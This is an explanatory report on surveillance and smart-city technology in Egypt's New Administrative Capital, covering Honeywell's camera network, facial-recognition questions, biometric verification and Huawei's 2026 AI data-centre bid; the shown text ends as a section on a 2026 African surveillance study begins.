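# Surveillance, smart-city systems and Chinese technology in Egypt's New Administrative Capital

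## The new capital and its digital systems

The New Administrative Capital (NAC) is a planned city in the desert about 45 kilometres east of Cairo and, since 2024, Egypt's official seat of government. The state is building it as a smart city, one that runs its services on data from sensors, cameras, meters and apps. Officials present the technology as a remedy for Cairo's queues, leaks and traffic, while digital-rights groups call the new capital a "surveillance city". The technology suppliers come from several countries. The American company Honeywell supplied the best-documented camera system, and the Chinese company Huawei is among the city's technology partners.

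### A capital with 30,000 residents

President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi launched the project in March 2015 at an economic conference in Sharm el-Sheikh. Bayoumi's *The New Administrative Capital* puts the original plan at 700 square kilometres, about the area of Singapore, with 6.5 million inhabitants and three building phases over seven to 12 years. Later figures in Daily News Egypt's *ACUD sets EGP 55bn investment target for 2025 to drive growth, innovation* are larger, at 230,000 feddans (about 966 square kilometres) and 8.5 million residents.

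The official reason for moving the capital was congestion in Cairo. "Our number one goal was to relieve the overcrowding and the traffic," a former head of the project said in National Geographic's *Egypt's audacious plan to build a new capital in the desert*. Dezeen's *Everything you need to know about Egypt's new capital city* reports that critics suspect another motive, arguing that a government 45 kilometres outside Cairo has less to fear from crowds like those that filled Tahrir Square in 2011 and 2013.

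Everything built so far is part of phase one, which covers 168 square kilometres and includes the ministries, parliament, a business district with Africa's tallest tower, and housing. An undated paid advertisement, CairoScene's *Tracking the Growth of Egypt's New Capital*, put this phase at 70 percent complete and phase two at the master-planning stage. Phase two is behind the schedule reported in Reuters' *Egypt plans expansion of new capital as first residents trickle in* (2024), which had work starting in 2024 and ending in 2027.

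The government moved faster than the population. Civil servants transferred in July 2023, and Sisi took the oath for a third term in the new city on 2 April 2024, which made it the official capital. In November 2025 the city's developer renamed it "The New Capital" for formal correspondence, according to Egyptian Streets' *Egypt's New Administrative Capital Officially Renamed 'The New Capital'* (2025). The cabinet, the ministries and parliament now work there. In October 2026 the central bank's move was still some months away, with 18 other banks due to follow, according to CairoScene's *New Capital Targets 250,000 Residents Within Three Years* (2026).

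That same month Khaled Abbas, who chairs the development company, put the resident population at around 30,000, under half a percent of the planned 6.5 million. Abbas expects 60,000 by the end of 2026 and 250,000 within three years. These forecasts deserve some caution, because a year earlier, according to Invest-Gate's *Khaled Abbas Highlights New Capital's Growth Plans and Upcoming Digital Licensing Program* (2025), Abbas had promised 300,000 to 400,000 within three years. The advertisement's count of 25,000 resident families is also hard to reconcile with a population of 30,000.

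Commuters outnumber residents in the new capital. A June 2026 headline in the Cairo daily Al-Shorouk quotes the head of the Administrative Capital company as counting 50,000 employees and 15,000 school and university students (Al-Shorouk's *رئيس شركة العاصمة الإدارية* (2026)). Most people who pass the city's cameras and card readers on a working day are therefore, for now, civil servants and other visitors who go home to Cairo in the evening.

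### The company that owns the city

A state-owned company, Administrative Capital for Urban Development (ACUD), builds and runs the NAC. The Egyptian armed forces own 51 percent of it. The New Urban Communities Authority, the housing ministry's agency for new towns, owns the other 49 percent, Werr reported in *Head of Egypt's new capital sees IPO in first half of 2024* (September 2023). EIPSS's *Egypt's New Administrative Capital* notes that the authority works under a 1979 law on new communities, whereas ACUD is a joint-stock company under investment law.

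ACUD sells land to property developers and rents buildings to the government, so the state is both its owner and its tenant. The government pays it around EGP 7 billion a year (about $140 million at 50 pounds to the dollar). CairoScene reports that ACUD has distributed about EGP 100 billion to shareholders over a decade. Abbas has talked since 2023 of floating 5 to 10 percent of the company on the stock exchange, but the two state bodies would still hold at least 90 percent.

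The company also does work that local governments do elsewhere. Developers can use ACUD's online licensing system to answer technical comments and obtain permits without appearing in person, according to a Cairo Governorate page. Abbas has said that all state entities have representatives at the company's headquarters so that residents can get education, health and other services there.

ACUD's ownership matters for access to data because the operator of a digital system decides, in practice, who can see its records. When a private utility or an independent council holds the records, a security agency has to ask an outside body for them, and that body may refuse, insist on a court order or publish the number of requests. If military intelligence wanted a list of everyone who entered a certain building on a certain night, it would ask ACUD, a company in which the armed forces hold the majority.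 The law may still forbid the handover, and officials say that Egyptian law will protect the data. But the shareholding removes one ordinary obstacle, an owner with its own reasons to refuse. The shareholding is not evidence that any agency has made such a request.

### Five layers

A smart city can be divided into five layers: sensing, network, storage, analysis and action. Data usually travels through them in that order, and a different company may supply each one.

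Sensors turn events into data, and the most visible ones in the NAC are cameras. Reuters' *From creaking Cairo, Egypt plans high-tech leap with new capital* (2021) described a network of at least 6,000, meant to cover every street and to track pedestrians and vehicles. Utility meters and card readers on doors are sensors too. Abbas based the year-end population forecast on applications for meter installations, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Egypt's New Administrative Capital Gains Official Momentum, but Residential Occupancy Remains Limited*. This is a harmless example of a recurring practice in smart cities, where data gathered for one purpose (connecting a flat to the water supply) is used for another (estimating how many people are moving in).

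The network carries data from the city's cameras and meters. Video needs a lot of capacity and normally travels over fibre-optic cable, while a meter reading is only a few bytes and can go by almost any route. ACUD also planned public Wi-Fi from lampposts. A Wi-Fi access point has to register each device that joins it, so the network also collects data of its own, including which phones were near a lamppost and when.

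ACUD turned to the French telecoms group Orange for data storage. In January 2020 Enterprise, an Egyptian business newsletter, reported a $135 million contract with Orange Egypt to establish, operate and manage the city's data centre. Orange's business arm designed the centre, and a company executive said it would host all of the city's smart platforms, in Tech Africa News' *Orange Business Services to design and build cloud-based ICT infrastructure* (2021). The planned services were traffic management, electricity, water and gas, video surveillance and smart buildings, along with cloud computing for private firms. Under this plan, camera footage and water bills would sit in the same facility, which makes them technically easier to combine, although a careful operator would keep them in separate databases. Orange Egypt was to run the centre for five years from a planned opening in the first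 half of 2021. If it opened on time, that term has ended, and the 2021 announcement named no successor.

Analysis software uses the stored data to add up a bill, count cars at a junction or raise an alarm when a reading looks wrong. ACUD signed a contract with Honeywell and the telecoms operator Etisalat Misr for a city platform of this kind, with data analytics, a city-wide dashboard for managers, and a portal and mobile app for citizens. Enterprise reported the deal and said the parties did not disclose its value.

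The last layer is action, which depends on staff being on shift to respond to what the sensors detect. A police patrol goes to the junction, or a repair crew digs up the pipe. In early 2024 ACUD signed a contract with the German firm Dorsch and the Egyptian firm ECG for a joint venture to run its water and sanitation, according to Arab Finance. This layer was still taking shape in January 2026, when the prime minister stressed the need for emergency teams to monitor the utilities around the clock, according to Invest-Gate's *Prime Minister Reviews a Number of Work Files of the Administrative Capital*.

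### A keycard and a water bill

In 2021, ACUD promised smart cards and apps for unlocking doors and making payments, and a single app for utility bills, local services and complaints. A resident might, for example, come home at 18:40, open the lobby door with a keycard and pay the water bill on a phone in the lift. The city's own designs are not public, so the details below describe how access-control and billing systems ordinarily work.

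A reader at the door picks up the card's number and sends it over the building's network to a controller, which looks it up in a list of valid cards and releases the lock. The system logs the card number, the door, the time and that entry was granted, but not the resident's name. A second table, made when the resident collected the card, connects the number to a person and a flat, so anyone with access to both tables can trace that person's comings and goings. Analysis software may scan the log for oddities, such as a card that opens two distant doors within a minute. Usually the system only releases the lock, but if the software flags something, a guard may come to look.

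The water bill begins with meter readings taken weeks earlier. Each reading goes to the data centre and into the household's account, where billing software multiplies the volume by the tariff. Frequent readings show more than the sum owed, because a flat that uses no water for ten days is probably empty. When the resident taps "pay", the app records the account, the phone and the time, and the bank and the card network keep their own records of the payment. The payment clears the debt. If the readings had shown water running all night, the response might have been to send a plumber.

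In January 2019, ACUD and Mastercard agreed on a ten-year payments partnership under which a national bank would issue smart cards to the city's residents and employees. Mastercard agreed to integrate its payment systems with the city management system, according to Al-Aees, in *ACUD inks agreement with MasterCard to provide NAC with e-payments*. It is unclear whether the same card would open doors as well as pay bills. Mastercard has since said it aims to make the NAC Egypt's first cashless city. This would matter for privacy because cash is the only common means of payment that leaves no record of who paid.

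Each of these records reveals little by itself. They reveal more when someone joins them, which requires only a shared identifier or even a shared time. Suppose a street camera without face recognition films someone at the lobby door at 18:40. If the door log shows only one card used there in that minute, anyone with both records can name the person filmed. Whether the city can identify the people it films therefore depends on which databases ACUD allows its staff to connect, as well as on whether the NAC's cameras can recognise faces.

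### The budget and the official reasons

By September 2021 ACUD had signed technology and communications contracts worth $640 million, and Mohamed Khalil, then the company's head of technology, told Reuters that the total could reach $900 million in later phases. If the $640 million includes the Orange data centre, that contract accounts for about a fifth of it. The $640 million is equal to roughly 2 percent of the 500 billion pounds ACUD spent on phase one's infrastructure and buildings (about $32 billion at the exchange rate before the devaluations that began in 2022).

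Khalil promoted the systems mainly for their convenience, saying a citizen would be able to "manage all their life affairs from their mobile phone". Other officials said the systems would reduce waste, because sensors find leaks and faults early and residents can monitor their own consumption. The cameras were meant to regulate traffic, detect crime and make the streets safer. ACUD also had a commercial reason, as the Mastercard announcement lists better collection of ACUD's fees among the aims. Khalil wanted the technology to spread, and said the same model was going into all 14 of the new cities then under construction.

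These aims require different data. Finding leaks requires flow readings from pipes, but no names. Traffic lights can work from vehicle counts. Billing requires a household's identity, but not its members' movements. Crime detection is the aim that may require identifying people in public places, and it is the hardest to limit because the same search that finds a thief can also find a protester. A city could buy systems for the first three aims without the fourth, but ACUD bought all four together.

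The table lists the main suppliers. Each row records a contract, partnership or offer, but the system may not be running today.

| Supplier | System | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | Street-camera surveillance; city platform (with Etisalat Misr) | Sensing, analysis |
| Etisalat Misr | City platform (with Honeywell) | Analysis |
| Orange | City data centre | Storage |
| Huawei | Cloud, network and computing technology, partly supplied and partly only offered | Network, storage, analysis |
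| Mastercard | Payment cards for residents and employees | Sensing |
| Dorsch and ECG | Operation of water and sanitation | Action |

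## The Honeywell cameras, the command centre and facial recognition

Honeywell signed two contracts for the new capital, one for street cameras with a security command centre and one for a platform to run city services. It has publicly said the cameras would watch for crowds, traffic jams, theft and "suspicious people", but has not mentioned facial recognition.

### The two contracts

News of the camera contract came out on 27 December 2018. ACUD had ordered $31 million worth of digital security systems, according to Enterprise's *Honeywell to develop USD 31 mn-worth of security systems* (2018), which took the figure from ACUD's spokesperson via the newspaper Al Mal. The order covered cameras, posts, control systems and other devices, and ACUD expected them to be working by early 2020.

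Honeywell and ACUD signed the agreement on 21 February 2019, according to MENA Herald's *Honeywell to Deploy Public Safety and Security Infrastructure* (2019). In a press release carried by Zawya, Honeywell said that for phase one, it and a partner, MTI, would install more than 6,000 cameras and build an Integrated Command and Control Centre (ICCC), a single point of control for the capital's security systems. It did not describe MTI's share of the work. ACUD's general manager, a general, signed for ACUD. The American chargé d'affaires attended, as did another general, the deputy head of an "Information Systems Department". Honeywell did not say which part of the state that department belongs to.

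Honeywell and Etisalat Misr announced the platform contract in January 2020 at Intersec, a security trade fair in Dubai. Besides the dashboard and citizens' app, it covers a City Operations Centre, smart parking, street lighting, and metering for electricity, water and gas, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Honeywell, Etisalat Misr and ACUD to deploy technology for Egypt's smart city*. The announcement included no additional cameras. So, as announced, the operations centre handles services and the ICCC handles security. A link between them would let an operator check a camera alarm against a parking record, for example, but Honeywell did not describe such a link in either announcement.

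On 4 July 2026 Sisi opened the military's State Strategic Command Centre in the city, which is separate from Honeywell's command centre. Xinhua's *埃及国家战略指挥中心在新行政首都启用* (2026), citing the presidency, describes it as a crisis-management hub with intelligence-gathering capabilities, in one of the largest military complexes in the Middle East. The report does not mention street cameras, so the opening is not evidence that Honeywell's ICCC is running.

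### Price and density

Enterprise's *Honeywell signs agreement with Egypt to develop NAC security system* (2019) gives figures of $31 million and 6,000 cameras, which works out to about $5,170 per camera. If $31 million was the whole price, the average camera cost less than that, because the money also paid for posts and control systems and Honeywell promised "more than" 6,000 cameras. At that price, the contract would make up only about 5 percent of the $640 million in technology contracts that ACUD had signed by 2021.

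The contract covers only phase one, an area of 168 square kilometres, which works out at about 36 cameras per square kilometre, or one for every 170-metre square. This is a better measure than the average over the 700 square kilometres planned for the whole city, which is fewer than nine cameras per square kilometre, because most of the other 532 square kilometres has no streets to film.

Even the figure of 36 cameras per square kilometre is an average over land that includes building sites. Shorouk News' *تنفيذ 70% من المرحلة الأولى للعاصمة الإدارية الجديدة* (2026) put phase one at 70 percent complete in July 2026. If all the cameras stood in 70 percent of the area, the density there would be about 51 per square kilometre, but completing 70 percent of the work does not mean that 70 percent of the land is finished. Nobody has published a map of the cameras that would show the actual density.

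The network is dense for the city's current population, with 6,000 cameras for 30,000 residents, or one for every five. There is about one camera for every 16 people if the count includes the 50,000 employees and 15,000 students, assuming few of them also live there. At the planned population of 6.5 million, the same number of cameras would mean one for every thousand or more residents.

### From the street to a patrol car

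Honeywell has given only an outline of what would happen if someone left a suitcase in a square, so the details here are based on how such systems usually work.

The cameras compress their video and send it to the command centre. Honeywell said the feeds would travel over a wireless network. If each camera produced 4 megabits per second, 6,000 cameras would produce 24 gigabits per second.

At the command centre, software displays the feed and normally saves a copy. At the same assumed rate, one camera produces about 43 gigabytes a day and the whole network about 260 terabytes, so keeping everything for 30 days would take nearly 8,000 terabytes. A city can save money by keeping footage for less time or at lower quality. Honeywell has not said what retention period or video quality ACUD chose.

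Analysis software then picks out people and objects in each frame and tracks them across frames. It applies rules set by the operator, such as that an object has not moved for three minutes and nobody is within five metres of it. When the suitcase meets the rule, an alarm appears on an operator's screen with the location and a short clip. The software makes a network of this size usable, because watching all 6,000 feeds would take 120 people on every shift if each person could watch 50. Operators look mainly at the pictures that set off an alarm.

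The operator decides whether the suitcase is a threat and, if so, calls for help. Honeywell said the centre would coordinate "security response units, city police and medical dispatch". It promised automated alarms but not automated dispatch, and did not say who decides to send a patrol or whether police officers work in the centre.

Context's *CCTV cameras will watch over Egyptians in new high-tech capital* reported in January 2023 that government officials can view live feeds from the centre. It attributed this to Honeywell and noted that the company had not specified which officials. The claim is not in the release that Zawya carried, so Context may have taken it from another Honeywell statement.

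### Is the system running?

The cameras were due in early 2020, but Arab News' *Egypt plans high-tech leap with state-of-the-art new capital* (2021) still described them in the future tense that September. In January 2023, Context reported that more than 6,000 cameras "keep watch" over the first residents. This is the best evidence that ACUD installed them, but Context gave the same number that Honeywell had announced four years earlier and did not describe a visit to the command centre or a count of the cameras.

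Context also found that Honeywell had issued no updates on the camera project since 2019. Neither Khaled Hashem, the Honeywell executive who had signed the contract, nor Khaled Abbas of ACUD responded to Context's questions.

Later coverage has added little new information. In June 2026 the opposition site Egypt Window attacked the network as a tool of the police state in *6000 كاميرا أمريكية في العاصمة الجديدة لتعزيز قبضة الدولة البوليسية* (2026), but it relied on documents and reports dating back to 2019.

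The traffic expert Ahmed Hisham said on television in October 2026 that automated detection of traffic violations already operates in the new capital, according to Egypt Independent's *Automated traffic enforcement to arrive on Cairo's streets soon* (2026). He said the equipment detects speeding and some violations that radar and ordinary cameras miss. He did not name the supplier, so the equipment may be unrelated to Honeywell's cameras. No official, company or reporter in this coverage gives an opening date for the ICCC or says how many cameras work today.

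### Four capabilities

A camera network can have any of four capabilities, and having one does not imply having the next.

Recording stores video for later replay. Video analytics detects events, such as a crowd or an abandoned object, without necessarily identifying anyone. Number-plate reading converts the plate in an image to text and looks it up in a vehicle register, which identifies the car's owner, who may not have been driving. Face recognition turns a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and measures how close it is to a stored template. It can be used for verification, which compares a face with one record to check a claimed identity, as a phone does when it unlocks, or for identification, which compares a face with many records to find out who the person is.

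| Capability | Honeywell in 2019 | Officials and reporters | Still undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Feeds reach the command centre; nothing on storage | Context: officials can view live feeds | How long ACUD keeps footage and who can replay it |
| Video analytics | Crowds, congestion, theft, suspicious people or objects | Arab News: tracking of pedestrians and vehicles | The software, its error rate and its rules |
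| Number-plate reading | Not mentioned | Egypt Independent: automated detection of traffic violations | Whether the equipment reads plates |
| Face verification | Not mentioned | Context: keycards open buildings | Any door or gate that checks faces |
| Face identification | Not mentioned | Context: a feature of similar projects elsewhere | A face search, a watchlist or a database for this city |

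Hisham did not explain how the system works. Automatic plate reading is a reasonable guess, because an automated fine has to reach the car's owner, but an officer could instead read the plate from a photograph and type it in.

The evidence that the system identifies faces consists mainly of two phrases. Honeywell said its software would "observe suspicious people", and Arab News wrote of "tracking pedestrians". Software can do both without identifying anyone. It can flag a person for loitering or climbing a fence, and follow a figure across a square by shape and clothing. Honeywell did not define "suspicious", which could also mean that a person is on a watchlist. Matching people to a watchlist would require face identification.

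Honeywell's silence is weak evidence against face identification. A company announcing a showcase project has reason to advertise its most impressive features, but the announcement is more than seven years old, a security customer may ask a supplier to keep quiet, and ACUD could have added recognition software later without replacing the cameras. Context lists facial recognition among the technologies of similar projects "from Abu Dhabi to Tunisia", but does not report it in the new capital. The published accounts also contain very little about ministry entrances, stations and gates, so a face scanner there could easily have gone unreported.

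Camera placement would limit any later upgrade. A camera with a picture 1,920 pixels wide, covering a square 40 metres across, records 48 pixels per metre. A face 15 centimetres wide would get about seven pixels, far too few to recognise a stranger. If the same camera covered a three-metre doorway, the face would get 96 pixels, which can be enough. The cameras' models and positions would therefore show a good deal about what the network can do, but Honeywell published neither. It is also uncertain who made the cameras, because Honeywell had for years relabelled Chinese-made products, according to IPVM's *US Army Base To Buy Banned Honeywell Surveillance* (2019).

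### The database behind a name

To identify people on camera, facial recognition software needs a reference database of face images already tied to identities. Without one, it can at most detect that the same unknown person passed two cameras. The database need not be large. Photographs taken for the access cards of 50,000 employees would cover much of the weekday crowd, though there is no report that ACUD uses card photographs in this way.

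The Interior Ministry's civil status authority, which issues national identity cards, has a far larger set of photographs. In August 2026 the government announced a way for other systems to check faces against official identity records. The telecoms regulator had received about 4,000 complaints from people who found phone lines registered in their names without their knowledge. It responded by requiring a face check for new SIM cards, according to CairoScene's *New SIM Cards to Require Facial Biometric Verification* (2026). The customer shows an identity card and signs a contract, and the line starts working only if software matches the customer's face to the document. This is face verification, since the customer has already claimed an identity. The regulator said mobile operators would not store the biometric data.

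Operators also had to text the holders of all existing lines and tell them to sign new contracts at a branch or lose the line permanently, according to Egypt Independent's *Egypt to introduce biometric verification to address misuse of SIM cards* (2026).

Amira al-Adly, a member of parliament, objected on 16 August. In a television interview, Adly asked what the face data was for, who would protect it and who would oversee its use. Adly blamed the false registrations on employees who misused customers' identity cards to meet their targets, and argued that the state should address that cause before collecting more sensitive data. According to Egypt Independent's *MP raises concerns over Egyptian state collecting facial recognition data* (2026), Adly wanted a legal framework and a "sovereign entity" in charge of the data, not a ban. Adly also asked whether the scans were only about phone lines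 or part of preparations for a digital identity system.

Nine days later, on 25 August, the communications ministry and the Interior Ministry launched a biometric verification platform in trial operation, describing it as the core of a future national digital identity system, according to Veto's *إطلاق منظومة التحقق البيومتري الإلكتروني* (2026). The telecoms regulator built it with the state's IT development agency, licensed e-signature firms and the company CyShield. Telecompaper's *Egypt launches biometric verification and e-signature platform for digital services* lists the same partners.

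Mahmoud Badawi, an assistant communications minister, said the next day in Youm7's *مساعد وزير الاتصالات* (2026) that the platform had taken about two years to build. Work must therefore have begun around mid-2024, which suggests that the phone-line complaints prompted the platform's use rather than its construction. Badawi said its designers had left room for more services in other sectors.

Officials have been inconsistent about whether people can refuse the face check. CairoScene reported on 11 August that it would be mandatory for new SIM cards. Two weeks later, a Youm7 headline quoted the head of the regulator as calling biometric verification optional. The regulator may have changed the rule, or only the use of an app for the check may be optional.

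The coverage of these measures does not link them to the new capital's cameras, which would also need a different kind of search. When a phone customer presents an identity card, the system checks the customer against that person's record. To identify someone crossing a street, a camera system would have to search many records, so the Interior Ministry would have to permit one-to-many searches or hand over a copy of its photographs. The August platform would make such a step easier to imagine, since it already connects outside systems to the civil status authority, but a yes-or-no identity check does not itself allow anyone to search the database.

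### A hundred false alarms a day

If ACUD connected its cameras to a watchlist, most alarms could be wrong even with accurate software. In a hypothetical example, the system searches 100,000 faces a day, 10 of which belong to people on the list. It correctly flags 90 percent of listed people and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, which produces about 9 correct alarms and 100 false ones each day.

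- Of the 10 listed people, the system flags 9 and misses 1.
- Of the other 99,990 people, it flags 0.1 percent, or about 100.

Police would receive about 109 alarms, of which 9 would be correct and the rest, roughly 11 out of 12, would point to the wrong person. Most alarms would be wrong because listed people are rare, even though the system would raise no alarm for 99.9 percent of the people not on the list. On a day when no listed people came to the city, there would still be about 100 alarms.

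A longer watchlist makes this worse, because every extra record is another chance of a false match. If the chance of confusing any two strangers is *f* and the list has *N* people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, assuming the comparisons are independent. With *f* at one in a million, a list of 1,000 people gives the 0.1 percent used above. With a list of a million, the system would wrongly flag about 63 percent of passers-by. Searching every face against a national identity register would therefore require much more accurate software than searching for a few hundred wanted people.

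The operator can require a closer match before the system raises an alarm. Suppose a stricter setting cut the false alarms from 100 to 10 but found only 7 of the 10 listed people. Most alarms would still be wrong, and the police would miss three people instead of one.

Having a person check each alarm would catch many of the errors. At two minutes each, 109 alarms would take one operator a little over three and a half hours a day. But some errors would recur. A civil servant who looks like someone on the list might set off the alarm at the same camera every working morning.

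## Huawei and other Chinese technology

Most of Huawei's documented business in Egypt serves the country as a whole, and it has few documented links to the new capital. The company rents out computing capacity from a cloud region in Cairo and works on mobile networks with the operator Telecom Egypt. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, partly for military and surveillance use. There is no confirmed report that Egypt accepted the bid.

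| Involvement | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum with Telecom Egypt (2019) | National | Memorandum |
| Huawei Cloud region (2024) | Cairo, for customers anywhere | Operating |
| Five China-Egypt technology agreements (2024) | National | Announced, results unclear |
| Cloud agreement with Talaat Moustafa Group | Private developer | Agreement, reach in the new capital unclear |
| 5G equipment | National, share in the new capital unknown | Continuing partnership |
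| Huawei's data-centre summit (2026) | Egypt, with ACUD taking part | Promotional event |
| Government AI data centres (August 2026) | No known site | Bid |
| Chinese-brand street cameras | New capital | Undocumented |

### Cloud, 5G and a summit

Huawei and Telecom Egypt signed a memorandum of understanding in 2019. Such a memorandum states an intention to cooperate and normally contains no order or price, so it is evidence of a relationship but not of installed equipment.

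Huawei opened the cloud region in 2024 and announced plans to invest $300 million in Egypt over five years, according to *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest* by Alhurra, an Arabic-language broadcaster founded by the American government. The region is a group of data centres from which Huawei rents out computing and storage, so that customers can run software without buying servers. A ministry in the new capital could use it, but so could a private company in Alexandria, and the opening alone does not show who the customers are.

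In September 2024 Egypt and China announced five technology agreements covering worker training, a larger local Huawei operation, research in chip design, an open-source Arabic language model and an investment fund of up to $300 million. Alhurra lists the fund separately from Huawei's own $300 million plan, so the two figures may not refer to the same money.

Huawei also has a cloud agreement with Talaat Moustafa Group, one of Egypt's largest property developers, whose projects include a housing compound in the new capital. Developers typically run the gates and service-charge accounts of their compounds and choose where to store the records, so a deal like this could put residents' data on Huawei's servers without any contract with ACUD. It is unclear whether the agreement covers the compound in the new capital.

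Huawei's role in 5G is also unclear, so its share of the equipment in the new capital is unconfirmed. Telecom Egypt chose the Finnish company Nokia as a primary supplier of radio equipment, the antennas and base stations that phones connect to. Telecom Egypt has continued to work with Huawei on 5G, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which adds that Egypt has not disclosed whether Chinese equipment will form the network's backbone. The backbone matters more for surveillance than the antennas do, because a network's central systems track which base station each subscriber is near.

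Some of the privacy risk from 5G is the same whether Nokia or Huawei makes the antennas. 5G relies on very small cells packed closely together in populated areas, as the Egyptian digital-rights group Masaar explains in *5G Networks in Egypt*. Someone who knows which cell a phone is in can learn much more about its owner if the cell is 200 metres across than if it is two kilometres across.

In April 2026 Huawei held an AI data-centre summit in Egypt and released a reference design for such centres in North Africa, according to Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit* (2026). ACUD, the city's owner, took part. This suggests that it is on good terms with Huawei, but does not show that it bought anything, since companies hold such events to win customers.

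### The government's data centre and the cameras

The government's data and cloud centre is separate from Huawei's cloud region and from the city data centre that ACUD ordered from Orange. It is not established who built the government centre or supplied its equipment, so there is no basis for counting it as a Huawei project. One contractor usually builds a data centre's halls and others supply the servers, storage, switches and cooling, so even a confirmed Huawei component would not show that Huawei built the centre or can read the data stored there.

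There is no documented Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua or ZTE camera in the new capital. Honeywell's contract covers the main street network, but not every camera in the city. Banks, shops and housing compounds usually buy their own, and Hikvision and Dahua are among the world's largest manufacturers, so the city very likely has some of their cameras. Honeywell's street cameras could also be relabelled Chinese products. Inspecting the cameras or checking a parts list from the contract would settle the question.

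### The August 2026 tender

On 26 August 2026, Bloomberg's Mackenzie Hawkins reported that Huawei had responded to an Egyptian government tender for AI data centres. The report relied on documents and people familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. Huawei declined to comment, and Egypt's foreign ministry did not respond. Many outlets repeated Bloomberg's account of the bid without independently confirming it.

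Huawei offered 1,408 chips from its Ascend 950 series for a cloud to train AI models, and another 600, either from the same series or the older 910B, for two inference clusters. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model. For example, the training cloud might produce a model that reads Egyptian number plates, and an inference cluster would apply it to camera images. Huawei planned to build the infrastructure in 12 months. The centres were for military, surveillance and other government uses, according to an Arabic version of Bloomberg's report in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

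The total of 2,008 chips is small by AI industry standards. Together, the chips are roughly as capable as a few hundred top Nvidia processors, The Next Web reports. Mohamed Azzam, a technology-management specialist interviewed by Alhurra, called them an initial step that could support medium-sized government and business applications.

The bid's 600 inference chips are not a small number for surveillance, because analysing video takes far less computing than training a large language model. If each chip could process ten camera feeds, together they could handle 6,000 cameras, the size of Honeywell's order for the new capital. This only illustrates scale, and the accounts of the bid do not connect the chips to those cameras.

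Huawei's partner in the bid was iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition that also sells surveillance technology. The United States put both companies on a trade blacklist in 2019. Their 102-page presentation offered recognition of vehicles and individuals, "situation awareness" and a "one screen panoramic view of the city". One slide gave examples of "basic video applications" that carried the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The insignia suggests that the companies were advertising work for the Chinese police, but does not show that the ministry had any part in the Egyptian bid.

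The most serious claim about the offer is that it would identify people from Egypt's population registry. The Next Web and Al-Eqtisadiah both say the recognition would run against "a national population database", while Alhurra refers more loosely to "national databases". A ChinaTechNews.com article, *US-China AI Rivalry Escalates in Egypt* (2026), also mentions the "civil registry", which the other accounts do not. The claim is therefore well supported as a description of what the companies offered, but it does not show that the Interior Ministry agreed to open its identity records or that anyone has built the connection.

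The term "individual recognition" is also imprecise. The slide on video suggests face recognition, but iFlytek is best known for speech recognition, and the published accounts do not specify the method. If the system did use face identification to compare passers-by with a whole population, false matches would be hardest to avoid at that scale.

Neither The Next Web nor Alhurra places the project in the new capital. "The city" on the slide may mean the new capital, Cairo or no particular place, since sales presentations often reuse generic text. The new capital is a plausible site because the ministries are there, but a government data centre can serve them from elsewhere.

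3arabawy, in *State & Barracks*, describes a promotional film in which a security operations centre uses AI to process data from thousands of CCTV cameras across Egypt. The film presents the centre as a hub that joins several security services on one software platform. Such a centre would be a potential user of a national system. If the film is accurate, the Egyptian state already had a version of what Huawei and iFlytek were selling, from an unidentified supplier.

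### The American response

When the Trump administration learned of the bid, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival offer. Some commentators treated this outreach as a bid. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, wrote that Egypt was the first country to receive bids from both superpowers, but on the American side it described only outreach to the three companies. Just before Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo, Alhurra reported that it was unclear whether anyone had submitted a formal American proposal.

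Washington had other means of pressure. Egypt has needed American permission to import AI chips since 2023, so Washington can attach conditions to the licences. It also warned in 2025 that using some Ascend processors could violate American export controls, though it is not known whether officials raised this with Cairo. Such pressure can work. Malaysia announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips in 2025, then distanced itself from the project after the White House objected. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* shows that the chips still appealed to Malaysia afterwards.

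Xi arrived on 1 September and agreed with Sisi to "expand cooperation" on AI and technology. After Xi left, the Egyptian communications minister, Raafat Hindi, met an American consortium of data-centre developers, according to Lee's *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (2026). On 9 September Hindi announced a $1 billion AI data centre using Nvidia technology (Jornal de Brasília, *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão*, 2026). It would be Egypt's first large-scale centre of this kind, according to Nieuws.nl's *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026).

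Lee gives its capacity as 200 megawatts, which would make it far larger than Huawei's proposal. If each of Huawei's 2,008 chips needed two kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, they would draw about 4 megawatts in total. The announced price of $1 billion comes to only $5 million per megawatt. AI data centres usually cost several times that, including chips, so the $1 billion may cover only the buildings or a first phase.

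Later in September the communications ministry was preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on AI, computing and digital skills, as reported in *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026). In November the American company Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed developer Magnom Properties announced a $750 million AI data centre in the new capital, according to *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (XOL Africa, 2026). The AI computing project with the clearest connection to the city therefore has American and Saudi backing, not Chinese. It is unclear how this project relates to the $1 billion centre.

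None of these announcements decided the Huawei tender. The Nvidia-based centre may have replaced Huawei's project, but Egypt could also build both. On 8 September, a day before Hindi's announcement, Thompson (2026) wrote in ScheerPost that Egypt had yet to announce a decision. No confirmed report of an award to Huawei or anyone else has appeared since then, so as of December 2026 the project is best treated as an open bid.

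### Two billion dollars in 11 countries

The broadest research on Chinese surveillance systems in Africa is a March 2026 report from Britain's Institute of Development Studies (IDS). Researchers from the African Digital Rights Network mapped systems in 11 countries, including Egypt, that use face or number-plate recognition to monitor public spaces. Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi edited the report, and the Open Society Foundation funded it, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*.

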